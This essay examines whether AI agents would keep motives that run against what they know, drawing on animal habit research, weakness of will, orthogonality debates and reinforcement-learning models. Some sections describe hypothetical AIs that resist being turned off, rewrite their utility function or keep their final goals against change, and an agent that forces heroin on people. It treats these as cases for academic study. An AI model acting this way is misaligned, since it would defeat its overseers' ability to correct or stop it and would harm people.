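Rats can behave like the planner or like the table, depending on how much training they have had. In the usual experiment, called outcome devaluation, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rats eat until they are full or by pairing the pellets with illness. When the rats get the lever back, it delivers no food, so they can't learn from pressing it. Rats with moderate training press much less than before, but rats with extensive training keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

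Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain this by supposing that the brain has two controllers. One is a planner, which they associate with the prefrontal cortex. The other stores values, and they associate it with the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region long linked to habits. Each controller estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is. For each action, the brain uses the more certain estimate, even if it is lower.

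Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. One new observation affects its estimate of every action that could lead to the thing observed, whereas the other controller updates its stored values one step at a time, working back from the observation. But planning introduces errors, which Daw and colleagues assume build up with each step of the search, while looking up a stored value introduces hardly any. So with long training the stored value can become the more certain one, particularly for actions several steps away from the reward.

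Their simulations reproduced several details of the experiments. Pressing the lever became insensitive to devaluation after long training, but going to the food tray, the last step before eating, did not. They admit that the evidence about the food tray is weaker, since the effect in the experiment they show was significant only when several groups of rats were combined. Pressing also remained sensitive when rats had two actions for two different foods, because their experience was split between the actions and the stored values never became reliable enough to control behavior.

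Brain damage separates the two patterns. Rats that have lost the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum learn the task fairly normally, but their pressing stays sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* calls this kind of evidence a strong case for two forms of control, though it says the two probably depend on each other in a healthy animal. Daw and colleagues also describe their strict separation of the two as a simplification. Two controllers may or may not amount to two modules, but the worked example produced a stale value with only one table.

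Their description of the stored values is very close to the definition of a recalcitrant motivation. The values are "insensitive even to known changes in outcome value" until the animal takes the action again and gets the outcome. A rat may have learned that the pellets make it ill, and its planner may use that information, but the stored value of pressing the lever remains unchanged.

Daw and colleagues argue that both controllers aim at the same thing, and that storing values is sometimes the better way to get it, because nobody has the computing power to plan everything perfectly. Some economists had instead described such behaviour as an impulsive or emotional system interfering with a rational one. Daw and colleagues' account makes the argument about AI considerably stronger. An engineer could leave out a system that evolved for detecting snakes, but an artificial agent will always have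 limited time and computing power, and storing values saves both. If Daw and colleagues are right, stale motives should appear mostly in familiar tasks with many steps, where conditions have rarely changed.

Even planning in animals may not always use up-to-date values. For some actions, rats respond to a food's devaluation only if they have already tasted it in its devalued state, for example when they were full. The usual explanation is that the planner also stores a value for each food and revises it only when the rat tastes the food. A rat could then know exactly which food a lever produces but be wrong about how much it would now enjoy it. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes the planner's existing estimates more certain, which helps the planner, rather than the stored-value system, control behavior. They note that disabling the stored-value system would test the two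 explanations. If theirs is right, rats without that system should not need to taste the food first.

### Doing what one judges to be worse

The philosopher Julia Haas uses the same theory to explain weakness of will, which is doing one thing while judging that another would be better. Weakness of will is a puzzle for anyone who thinks that people always try to do what they judge best when they believe they are free to. In her contribution to Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Haas proposes replacing the ordinary idea of desire with reinforcement learning's ideas of reward and value.

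She describes three decision systems. The Pavlovian system produces automatic approach and withdrawal, the habitual system uses stored values, and the deliberative system plans. Control goes to the system likely to be most accurate for the decision at hand, which may not be the one that recommends the best action. If a person's judgements come from the deliberative system and the habitual system gets control, the person will do something they judge to be worse.

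Haas takes one of her examples from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagines lying in bed and realising he has forgotten to brush his teeth. He decides that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed and sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. Haas thinks brushing has a high stored value because it has so often been worth doing, and that the habitual system gets control because it has a good record in such familiar situations.

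I'm not sure how well the example fits, if one takes the theory literally.

A stored value belongs to an action in a particular situation, and Davidson doesn't usually pick up his toothbrush while lying in bed in the dark. A commuter who turns onto the usual road despite knowing that it is closed would be a clearer case.

Haas's other example is J. L. Austin's diner, who calmly takes more than his share of an ice-cream dessert. Here the Pavlovian system interferes with planning. The dessert is so attractive that the diner stops considering the option of going without. Haas bases this on an experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues, in which people stopped exploring a series of choices once it contained a large early loss. But if the diner is no longer considering the alternative, it's unclear how he can judge it better. Haas replies in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*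 (2018) that he may still be aware of an option that his decision systems have dropped.

In the same paper, Haas predicts that this kind of weakness will correct itself, because the habitual system keeps learning. Davidson might get out of bed once or twice, but he would notice that it left him worse off and stop. Habits therefore explain absent-minded slips much better than they explain a fear or craving that lasts for decades. Haas also places basic emotional responses such as fear in the Pavlovian system, so by her classification the fear of Fido isn't a habit.

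Zina Ward, another contributor to the roundtable, warns that a theory of this kind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on". Nora Heinzelmann offers an explanation that needs no partitions. People give less weight to rewards that are further away, so in the afternoon someone can prefer a good night's sleep to dessert, then prefer dessert when the waiter arrives. Heinzelmann admits that this can't easily describe a person who orders the dessert while judging that it would be better not to. Recalcitrant motives also conflict with what a person judges at the same moment, so her explanation leaves them unexplained.

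### Five attempts to create habits in people

If stored values explain why people's motives persist, long practice should make people keep working for things they have stopped wanting, as it does with rats. Before 2018 only one experiment, reported by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had shown this in people. Participants who had practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they were sick of, while those who had practised for one day pressed less.

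de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect, with 304 people in all, and failed each time. In their first experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, against 2 per cent for the other wrist, and the students with more practice were not significantly worse at telling the two apart.

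The second experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal. The statistics came closer to showing an effect of practice, but the people with the most practice adjusted no less than those with the least. In the third, people earned coins by responding to pictures and then learned that some of the coins had become worthless. Whether they had seen a picture 32 times or 160 times made no difference.

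The last two experiments, one in New York and one in Amsterdam, closely copied Tricomi's procedure. People in the three-day groups pressed the buttons about 8,600 and 11,400 times on average, compared with about 1,900 and 2,100 times in the one-day groups. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. The three-day and one-day groups reduced their pressing for that snack by similar amounts. In these two experiments and the one with the coins, the results were about four times more probable under the hypothesis that the length of training didn't affect how people responded to devaluation than under the hypothesis that it did.

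De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. Participants kept responding to some extent for things they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments, but more practice did not increase this responding. Three days of practice may also be too short to form a habit, since a diary study they cite found that it took 66 days on average. Tricomi's participants were in a noisy brain scanner, which may have been stressful enough to interfere with planning.

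Later researchers have had similar difficulties. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* again found that repetition did not increase habitual responding, and notes that even the effect in rats does not always replicate. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a test in which responding prevents the reward from arriving, but the test did no better at detecting habits.

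Even the responses that remained may not come from habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that experimenters who don't devalue a reward thoroughly enough can mistake purposeful behaviour for habit, since someone who has eaten a lot of crisps may still want a few more. *Hierarchical Action Control* adds that brain-damaged animals may fail to respond to devaluation because they have trouble retrieving what they learned. It also reports that extensively trained animals are insensitive to devaluation only when the experimenters withhold the food during the test. This seriously limits the comparison with Fido, because Fido is there every morning and does no harm.

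Stored values can still be defended, because healthy people may form them and then override them by planning. De Wit and colleagues suggest something similar for obsessive-compulsive disorder, where patients kept avoiding a disconnected shock more than other people did. The patients may have been worse at planning, with habits no stronger than anyone else's. If healthy people do override stored values, the experiments could miss recalcitrant motives altogether, because they count button presses. A fearful flyer who boards the plane has overridden the fear but still has it. In the Amsterdam experiment, people with three days of training were in fact more likely to say that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to.

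Other evidence is less favourable to this argument. Researchers can use a person's choices in a separate task to estimate how much that person relies on planning and how much on model-free learning. According to de Wit and colleagues, the planning estimate predicted how well people adjusted to devaluation, but the model-free estimate did not. If stored values like those in the worked example kept people working for unwanted rewards, the people who relied on them most should have adjusted worst.

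Cues seem to affect choices more reliably than practice does. When people could press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms, a picture they had learned to associate with popcorn made them favour the popcorn key. That preference apparently persists after the popcorn is devalued, even with very little training, although the same people adjust to the devaluation when the picture is absent.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

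Stored values should also be slow to change when something becomes more desirable. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this in rats. Each time a metal lever briefly appeared, the rats then got a solution as salty as the Dead Sea, so they came to find the lever itself repulsive.

The experimenters then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium. The rats had almost certainly never lacked sodium before, since, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out, the normal diet of laboratory animals contains plenty of it. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it. They had not tasted the solution since their need for salt began, and it had disgusted them every time before.

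A stored value alone can't explain this. The lever's value was negative and should have stayed negative until the rats tasted the salt again and liked it. Strengthening or weakening stored values in response to the need for salt wouldn't explain it either, because a negative number multiplied by a positive one stays negative. Robinson and Berridge therefore reject what they call the dominant idea in addiction neuroscience, that cravings set off by cues are simply the products of past learning about rewards.

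In a 2014 analysis of the result, Peter Dayan and Kent Berridge proposed that the rats had learned that the lever predicted salt in particular, and that their brains re-evaluated salt according to the body's current needs. This resembles planning because it uses a prediction of a specific outcome, but the prediction is based on a cue and does not require the animal to choose an action. Dayan and Berridge thought planned actions might be slower to change, because an animal may have to taste an outcome again before it revises the outcome's value. That contrast may not be sharp, since *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* says that rats short of sodium also work harder at actions associated with salt, even if they have never been short of it before.

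So caching can't fully explain what animals want, and some of their wants change faster than any stored value could. But the experiment doesn't show that knowledge changes wants. The rats wanted something that all their experience had taught them to avoid because their bodies had changed, not because they had learned a new fact about the lever or the solution.

A person's craving for nicotine might work this way. The sight of a cigarette could bring nicotine to mind, and the brain could evaluate it according to the state of the body, without using the person's beliefs about lung disease. The craving would then persist against known facts, but it wouldn't be out of date or depend on a mistake about what smoking leads to. More experience of smoking would not correct it, whereas more experience would eventually correct the entry for A.

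## The argument that unity would leave final goals unchanged

Correcting someone's beliefs can't remove a craving that doesn't depend on a false belief. The same may be true of everything an agent wants for its own sake. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, calls a passion "an original existence", meaning that it isn't a copy of anything. A belief about a dog is false if it misrepresents the dog, but a man's thirst doesn't represent anything, so, like his height, it can't be false or contradicted by any truth.

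Facts can still change instrumental goals. A man who learns that his bottle contains petrol, not gin, stops wanting to drink from it, but he still wants gin.

This suggests a reply to the claim that a unified AI's motives would respond to what it knew. A Humean can accept the claim for the AI's instrumental goals but deny it for its final goals. If nothing counts against wanting paperclips for their own sake, an agent could have no recalcitrant motives and still want only paperclips.

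### An agent that wants kestrels

Suppose an artificial agent manages a nature reserve, and its only final goal is to have as many kestrels there as possible. It expects 12 kestrels next year if it puts up nest boxes and 10 if it doesn't, so it wants to put them up. Then it learns that the local martens raid nest boxes, and that putting up the boxes would leave only 7 kestrels. A unified reasoner would immediately stop wanting to put them up, and any remaining desire to do so would be recalcitrant.

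Next the agent learns that an engineer chose its goal by tossing a coin between kestrels and barn owls. A person might find this unsettling, but the agent can only judge whether to switch to owls by the number of kestrels that would result. It expects 10 kestrels if it keeps its goal and perhaps 4 if it switches, because the owls would take some of the nesting places, so it keeps its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes the same mechanism in an AI that considers changing its goal from making paperclips to preserving ecosystems. He also describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless its captive adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the captive agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips.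 The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

Because of cases like this, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) separates two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment, and the weak version is only that almost any pairing is possible in some environment. The ultimatum counts against the strong version, but it doesn't show that a fact can refute a final goal, because changing the goal served the old one.

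### Bostrom's defence of orthogonality

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the thesis using "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to have complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

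Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. If he was right, a more intelligent agent could acquire any number of true beliefs without acquiring a new final goal. But Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he also considers the possibility that some beliefs motivate by themselves. For example, it might be impossible to believe that suffering is bad without being moved to prevent it. An agent with that belief could still have an overriding desire for paperclips, like the one discussed in the dispute with moral realists. Another agent might be extremely intelligent without acquiring such a belief. Or someone might build a system that has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires but still pursues a goal very effectively.

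The overriding desire is awkward for a Humean who also wants the agent to be free of recalcitrance. If the agent knows that paperclips are worthless, and this knowledge motivates it, but its desire for them remains stronger, then it has a desire that persists against something it knows. Orthogonality would be true of that agent, but unity would not have made its motives respond to its knowledge. The agent that never acquires the belief is easier to reconcile with unity, because a unified reasoner has to use what it knows but needn't know everything. Bostrom similarly says that an agent might reason perfectly about means and ends but lack a faculty needed to comprehend moral facts.

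He also remarks that, for an agent to have a set of motivations at all, they may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes". This is a weaker requirement than unity. Goals must influence decisions, since a goal that sat in a file and never affected a choice would not be the agent's goal. Unity also requires knowledge to influence evaluation. The kestrel agent meets both requirements, because its goal guides its decisions and everything it learns about martens can affect how it rates a plan, although nothing it learns changes the standard it rates plans by.

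Stuart Armstrong, who defends a slightly narrower version of the thesis, describes designs in *General purpose intelligence* in which the agent's utility function is "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module". This function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and an engineer could swap it for another. Such an agent looks modular, so someone might object that it isn't unified.

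Whether the objection works depends on whether there are facts about what is worth wanting, and the AI's design can't settle that. If the fear of Fido is encapsulated, it can't use some of the information about him. A Humean will say that the utility function doesn't describe the world, so there is no information it fails to use. A moral realist will say that some things are worth wanting and paperclips are not, so the utility function can't use the most important information there is.

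Bostrom's thesis is also only about which agents are possible. He says that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might not be easy in practice. The thesis is therefore a reason not to infer that a unified AI must have good goals, but it doesn't imply that the AIs people actually train will have fixed goals.

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, see a problem in the narrow meaning of "intelligence". They imagine a superintelligent program that plays Go. People who worry about such a program suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Yet to think about being turned off, the program already has to consider more than the game. Müller and Cannon see no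 principled reason why it couldn't go on to consider its own goal too. They point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones.

Häggström replies that the program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. It will conclude that, other things being equal, killing everyone would not be bad, because for this program "bad" means "leading to fewer wins". More intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false propositions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, and by the program's definition of "bad", the proposition that killing everyone would be bad is also false.

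The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that something else was worthier and switch to that. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up.

This is consistent, but it makes the Humean reply less informative. If any change of goal after reflection shows that the earlier goal wasn't final, then reflection leaves final goals unchanged by definition. To predict what a particular machine would do, we would first have to find out whether its goal was final. Häggström's reading of "bad" also assumes that the word has no meaning independent of the agent's goals, and he leaves the dispute over moral realism unsettled.

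### Gillis and the mind of many parts

People seem to change their final goals, and Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, thinks they can because their minds are plural. He asks what happens when an agent's goal refers to things in its picture of the world and the agent then adopts a very different picture. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum picture in which atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, it isn't obvious how it should judge whether it has succeeded.

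According to Gillis, people get through such crises because no single utility function governs them. Someone fetching coffee in the morning has different thoughts available, with different strengths, from the same person walking across campus in the evening. Many versions of the person therefore work on a disturbing discovery, helped by the points of view of other people that they carry in their heads. Some versions cope better than others and pass on their inclinations when the versions merge again. Gillis concludes that an AI capable of radically new science would have to be open to changes in its values, so a paperclip maximiser would either fail at that science or drift away from paperclips before it became dangerous. He admits that many other kinds of AI could still be dangerous.

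On Gillis's view, division lets knowledge change motives, which is nearly the reverse of the modular view that division prevents this. But the two views involve different sorts of division. Whatever produces the fear of Fido keeps information out, whereas Gillis's versions of a person share one network and exchange both ideas and values. A mind like that could even count as a unified reasoner, since a unified reasoner can have several goals.

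His claim that a rigid utility function would not come through a change of world-model is too strong as it stands, because de Blanc carried one through. De Blanc's agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc used a program to search for the mapping between the two models that lets each predict the movements and observations in the other as closely as possible. If U is the old utility function and φ(x) is the old place that corresponds to a new place x, then the new utility function is

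U′(x) = U(φ(x)).

Where a new place corresponds partly to two old ones, the agent averages their utilities. The best mapping from ten runs matched each new end with the old end on the same side, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, which seems correct.

The mapping translates other goals less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the mapping would give the fourth of the five a utility of 1 and the middle one a utility of about 0.5. That's a reasonable guess, but the agent's original goal covered only four places, so it doesn't determine the right utilities for five. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A related problem affects AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that Armstrong's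 essay used to support orthogonality. Armstrong accepted a commenter's correction that AIXI can't have a fixed goal about what is in the world without major redesign, because its models of its environment can contain very different kinds of things.

Some final goals may not translate into a more accurate picture of the world. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI whose programmers want it to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. The AI first encourages compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about people to conclude that souls don't exist. Hume's account allows for this, since the goal rested on the false belief that they do. An agent can therefore learn that its final goal has no object, but it can't infer from that fact what to want instead.

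Gillis is right that an agent with only that goal would be in trouble, but this shows only that the agent needs more than one goal, not that it needs a plural mind. If the programmers had also told it to relieve suffering, it could still do that, and one utility function can include both aims. Armstrong suggests combining several agents' goals in a single algorithm, and expects little or no loss of intelligence from doing so.

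Gillis also cites no studies of how people cope with a change of worldview, and their flexibility has other possible explanations. Häggström attributes it to people not clearly knowing their final goals, so that they try out different ones and are easily influenced by others. Bostrom agrees that much of the apparent change in people's final goals may come from changing beliefs about what those goals are, but he thinks some of the change is real. For example, someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love that child for its own sake after it is born.

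### New facts about an old goal

Suppose the kestrel agent learns that the birds it has been counting belong to two species, the common kestrel and the lesser kestrel. It now has to decide whether it wants both. The news can greatly change what it does, including how it spends its money and which predators it worries about, even though it hasn't discovered that kestrels aren't worth having.

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, call this kind of change representation drift. The agent's goal stays the same, but its understanding of what the goal refers to changes. For example, someone who protects pets might decide that cows are pets and start protecting them too. In motivation drift, the preference itself changes, as when a person learns to like mushrooms.

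Representation drift can be as dangerous as a change of goal. Herd and colleagues describe an agent that sets out to make people happy in ordinary ways, learns more about happiness, and decides that it would do better by forcing heroin on them. An observer would probably say that its values had changed, but as the agent understands it, it still wants what it always wanted and has found a better way to get it. A sharp change in an AI's behaviour after it learns a fact therefore doesn't by itself show that the fact changed its final goal.

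The two-species case also shows a limit of the Humean reply. An agent has to classify things to apply any final goal, and it classifies them by its beliefs. If several ways of extending "kestrel" fit the agent's old usage equally well, its old goal and all the facts together may not determine what it should now pursue.

An engineer could try to prevent motivation drift by fixing an agent's goals in advance and making it calculate how well each action would serve them. Herd and colleagues think this makes representation drift worse, because the agent has only those few goals to interpret. People are less vulnerable because value spreads by association. Herd and colleagues give the example, from a dissertation by Pärnpuu, of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. At first the Christian helped the poor to follow God's word and reach heaven. Herd and colleagues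 suggest that over the years helping the poor became rewarding in itself, so it no longer depended on religious belief.

Once a person's instrumental goal has turned into a final one, facts that would have removed it before no longer do. The Humean reply is still correct about the person's goals at any one moment, but predicting which of an agent's goals facts can change also requires knowing how the agent acquires goals.

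### Correcting a motive or endorsing it

The former believer's charity is much like a rat's pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, in that the motive has outlasted the reason for it. But the charity doesn't seem to be a fault, and the former believer wouldn't want to lose it.

A cached value is an estimate, so unlike thirst, it can be false. Suppose a unified agent finds a stale cached value for a route that no longer leads to any reward, and can see from its model of the world that the correct value is 0. If the agent wants reward and has no separate attachment to the route, it should correct the value, which would save it wasted trips.

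*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows why an agent willing to rewrite its cached values need not be willing to rewrite its goals. The paper considers agents that can change either their policy, which determines how they act, or their utility function, which determines how they judge outcomes. In one example, engineers build an agent to play chess for a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent discovers that it can give itself a new utility function, one that assigns 1 to every outcome, by typing a command.

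With a discount factor of 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agent averages 0.5 by playing chess, its future is worth 5. An agent that judges the future by the utility function it will have then prefers 10 to 5, so it types the command that sets its utility to 1 at every step. An agent that judges the future by its present utility function counts only the reward it would get for chess after typing the command. If it would stop playing, that reward is 0, so it leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

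By that standard, fixing the stale entry is an improvement but giving up chess is not, so an agent can be eager to correct its cached values and still be determined to protect its final goal. However, Everitt and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time. A real agent might recognise a stale value but be able to change it only through further experience, just as a fearful flyer who recognises the fear still has to sit through the flight.

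We can't tell from persistence alone whether an agent endorses a motive or regards it as an error. A better test would be to offer to remove the motive. Many fearful flyers would take a harmless pill that ended their fear. The former believer would presumably refuse one that ended their concern for the poor, even though both know that their motive has lost its original support. The test can mislead when the choice has other consequences. Häggström's paperclip maker, for example, gave up a goal it fully endorsed.

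Learning where a motive came from doesn't necessarily change it either. Tegmark points out that people know evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to offspring, yet they still use contraceptives. They don't treat the desire as a faulty attempt to reproduce, because reproduction was never their own reason for having it. He worries that a sufficiently intelligent AI might likewise see the goals its programmers gave it as a fact about its history that it has no reason to respect.

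It is fairly clear what counts as an error for an agent with a separate utility function. It is less clear for an agent whose values spread by association, because the stale value may be among the values it uses to judge. Someone might spend thirty years building a business to provide for their children, who are now rich. Given the same facts, that person could decide either that the long hours are a habit to break or that the business is worth the hours for its own sake. Herd and colleagues suspect that even a very capable AI would need model-free values, at least to decide which lines of thought to pursue, so it might well face choices of this kind. A later essay, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, considers an agent based on a language model that works out its own goals, and finds the agent's conclusions very hard to predict.

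## Whether stored habits require separate modules

Someone who thinks recalcitrant motives come from modules can accept that stored values go out of date without giving up that view. In the earlier example, an agent learned that action B had stopped producing a reward, but its stored value for A, the action that led to B, stayed at 9. The entry for A couldn't use information the agent had recorded elsewhere, so it seems to be a very small encapsulated module, and the rival explanation seems to be the modular one with a different name.

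Whether this answer works depends on what "module" means. A module might be a component that evolution or an engineer built in, or one trained separately from the rest. Or the word might apply wherever information fails to get from one place to another, even inside a single learner that nobody divided into components.

The modular argument about AI depends on modules being built in, because engineers can't prevent a gap between knowledge and motive just by choosing not to install it, as they could with a fear system. If every such gap counts as a module, it becomes nearly true by definition that modules make motives persist against known facts and that a unified reasoner has no modules. But then an engineer who has left out every built-in module still has no reason to think that the result is a unified reasoner. The rival explanation requires only that such gaps arise in learners without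 built-in modules, so calling the gaps modules doesn't affect it.

### A habit system built by hand

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, describe an animated character with a habit module in the built-in sense. One component holds habits drawn from a collection of 571 that people show in everyday life, each paired with a cue that triggers it. Another component, which runs on a language model, proposes actions that would serve the character's goal, predicts what every available action would lead to, and scores the results. An arbiter then calculates for each action

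U = w₁Q + w₂H

and picks the action with the highest total. Q is how well the action would serve the goal, H is how strong a habit it is, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Stress and mental load shift weight towards habit.

Suppose stress has brought the weights to 0.3 for value and 0.7 for habit strength. A habit with a strength of 0.8 and a value of 0.1 scores 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. A better action, with a value of 0.9 but no habit behind it, scores 0.27. The character carries out the habit, even though its planning component gives the other action nine times the value. The designers could remove such behaviour by emptying the habit memory, and the character would still plan as before.

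The agent with the table has nothing comparable to remove. Deleting the entry for A would leave it with no estimate of A. To make it respond to the news about B, an engineer would have to change how it learns or how it chooses.

### A habit system that forms during training

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, describe an agent that falls between these cases. It has two neural networks of the same design, and both receive the same information. One network, the control policy, chooses every action. The other, the default policy, learns to predict what the control policy will do. Training aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

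E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

E[R] is the agent's expected reward, π is the control policy and π₀ is the default policy. L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy, roughly how many bits it would take to write it down. L(π|π₀) is how many more bits it would take to write down the control policy, given the default policy. The number λ sets how heavily both lengths count against reward.

The penalty on L(π₀) keeps the default policy simple. In practice, training adds noise to the default policy's connections and favours as much noise as possible. A noisy connection can't carry much information, so the default policy keeps only the patterns that help most in predicting the control policy. The penalty on L(π|π₀) makes the default policy copy the control policy, and makes the control policy give up some reward to stay close to the default.

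In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two corners of a grid the agent had to reach. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues' *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the cue indicated one corner in 90 per cent of the trials and the other in 10 per cent. After training, the agent could reach either corner. When the researchers removed the control policy and left only the default policy, the agent always went to the corner that had been cued more often, whatever the cue indicated.

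The default policy had always received the cue. In a related navigation task, the researchers measured how much each input affected the default policy and found that it had learned to ignore the cue for the goal. Using the cue would have made the policy more complicated and would seldom have improved its predictions. Designers of earlier agents with a default policy chose by hand which information each network received, but here the difference in what the networks used came from training.

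A modularist can point out that the researchers put two networks in the agent, called them modules, and penalised only one for complexity. So the model shows that a part can become insensitive to a fact it receives, without anyone blocking the fact, but it doesn't show that a single network would divide itself in this way.

Moskovitz and colleagues also tried the agent on the two-step task, which psychologists use to tell planning from model-free learning. A person or agent first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes to the other one, and one second stage gives rewards more often. Suppose an agent chooses the left option, lands in the right option's usual stage, and gets a reward. An agent that merely strengthens rewarded actions will choose left again, while a planner will choose right because that is more likely to lead back to the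 rewarded stage.

With some settings, the control policy behaved like the planner and the default policy like the model-free learner, although nobody had told either network which method to use. Removing the control policy made the agent's choices less like a planner's. The 2024 paper says this division appeared only "under certain carefully-chosen parameterizations". With many other settings, both networks showed mixtures, and either pattern could appear in either network. It counts this in the model's favour because people and animals show mixtures too. Training can therefore produce a separate planner and habit system, but often doesn't.

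### Pressing a lever that no longer pays

The same agent shows how a motive can persist after the agent has received information against it. Moskovitz and colleagues gave it a choice between a lever, which gave a reward of 1 half the time, and leisure, which always gave 0.1. The lever stopped giving rewards after 100 to 2,000 trials. The longer the agent had practised, the more it kept pressing, and removing the default policy reduced the effect.

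The penalty for departing from the default policy explains why. It is 0.1 times the distance between the control policy π and the default policy π₀, measured as Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] over the available actions a. Suppose practice has led the default policy to press the lever with probability 0.95. If the control policy switched entirely to leisure, the distance would be ln(1/0.05), or about 3, and the penalty would be about 0.3, while the reward for leisure is only 0.1. The control policy can therefore learn that pressing brings no reward and still score better on its training objective by pressing most of the time. The pressing fades only as the default policy gradually changes too.

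The control policy has access to the fact about the lever, but that fact competes with a pull towards what the agent usually does, so encapsulation is a poor description of this. The fearful flyer who boards the plane might be in a similar state. The simulation has a weakness as an account of people, though, because it reproduces an effect of long practice on rats that de Wit and colleagues failed to find in people in five attempts.

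### Planning that emerges from model-free training

An agent can also learn to plan through training, without anyone building in that ability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 study in which Jane Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, on series of related tasks. The networks could then adapt to new tasks of the same kind without further changes to their connections, because the slow learning that had set the connections had produced a separate, faster learning process in the networks' activity. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

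The faster process needn't work like the slower one. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier study of the same effect, used a version of the two-step task in which one second stage paid off 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, assigned at random at the start of each episode. The training algorithm was model-free, but the network chose as a planner would, tending to switch options after an unusual transition led to a reward.

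According to the paper, this pattern has other explanations. Each option kept the same chances of leading to each second stage, so the network could have learned a simple rule, such as choosing left whenever the left-hand stage had just given a reward. The rule would respond immediately to new information about where the rewards were, but it would fail if someone swapped which option led where, much like the person who goes to a café's old address. For this reason, Moskovitz and colleagues let the options swap in their version of the task. They cite the 2018 study as showing that genuine planning can arise in recurrent networks under similar conditions.

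Examining a network's internals gives better evidence than observing its choices. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Some pushes can't be undone and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent learned by a model-free method, without an explicit model of the game.

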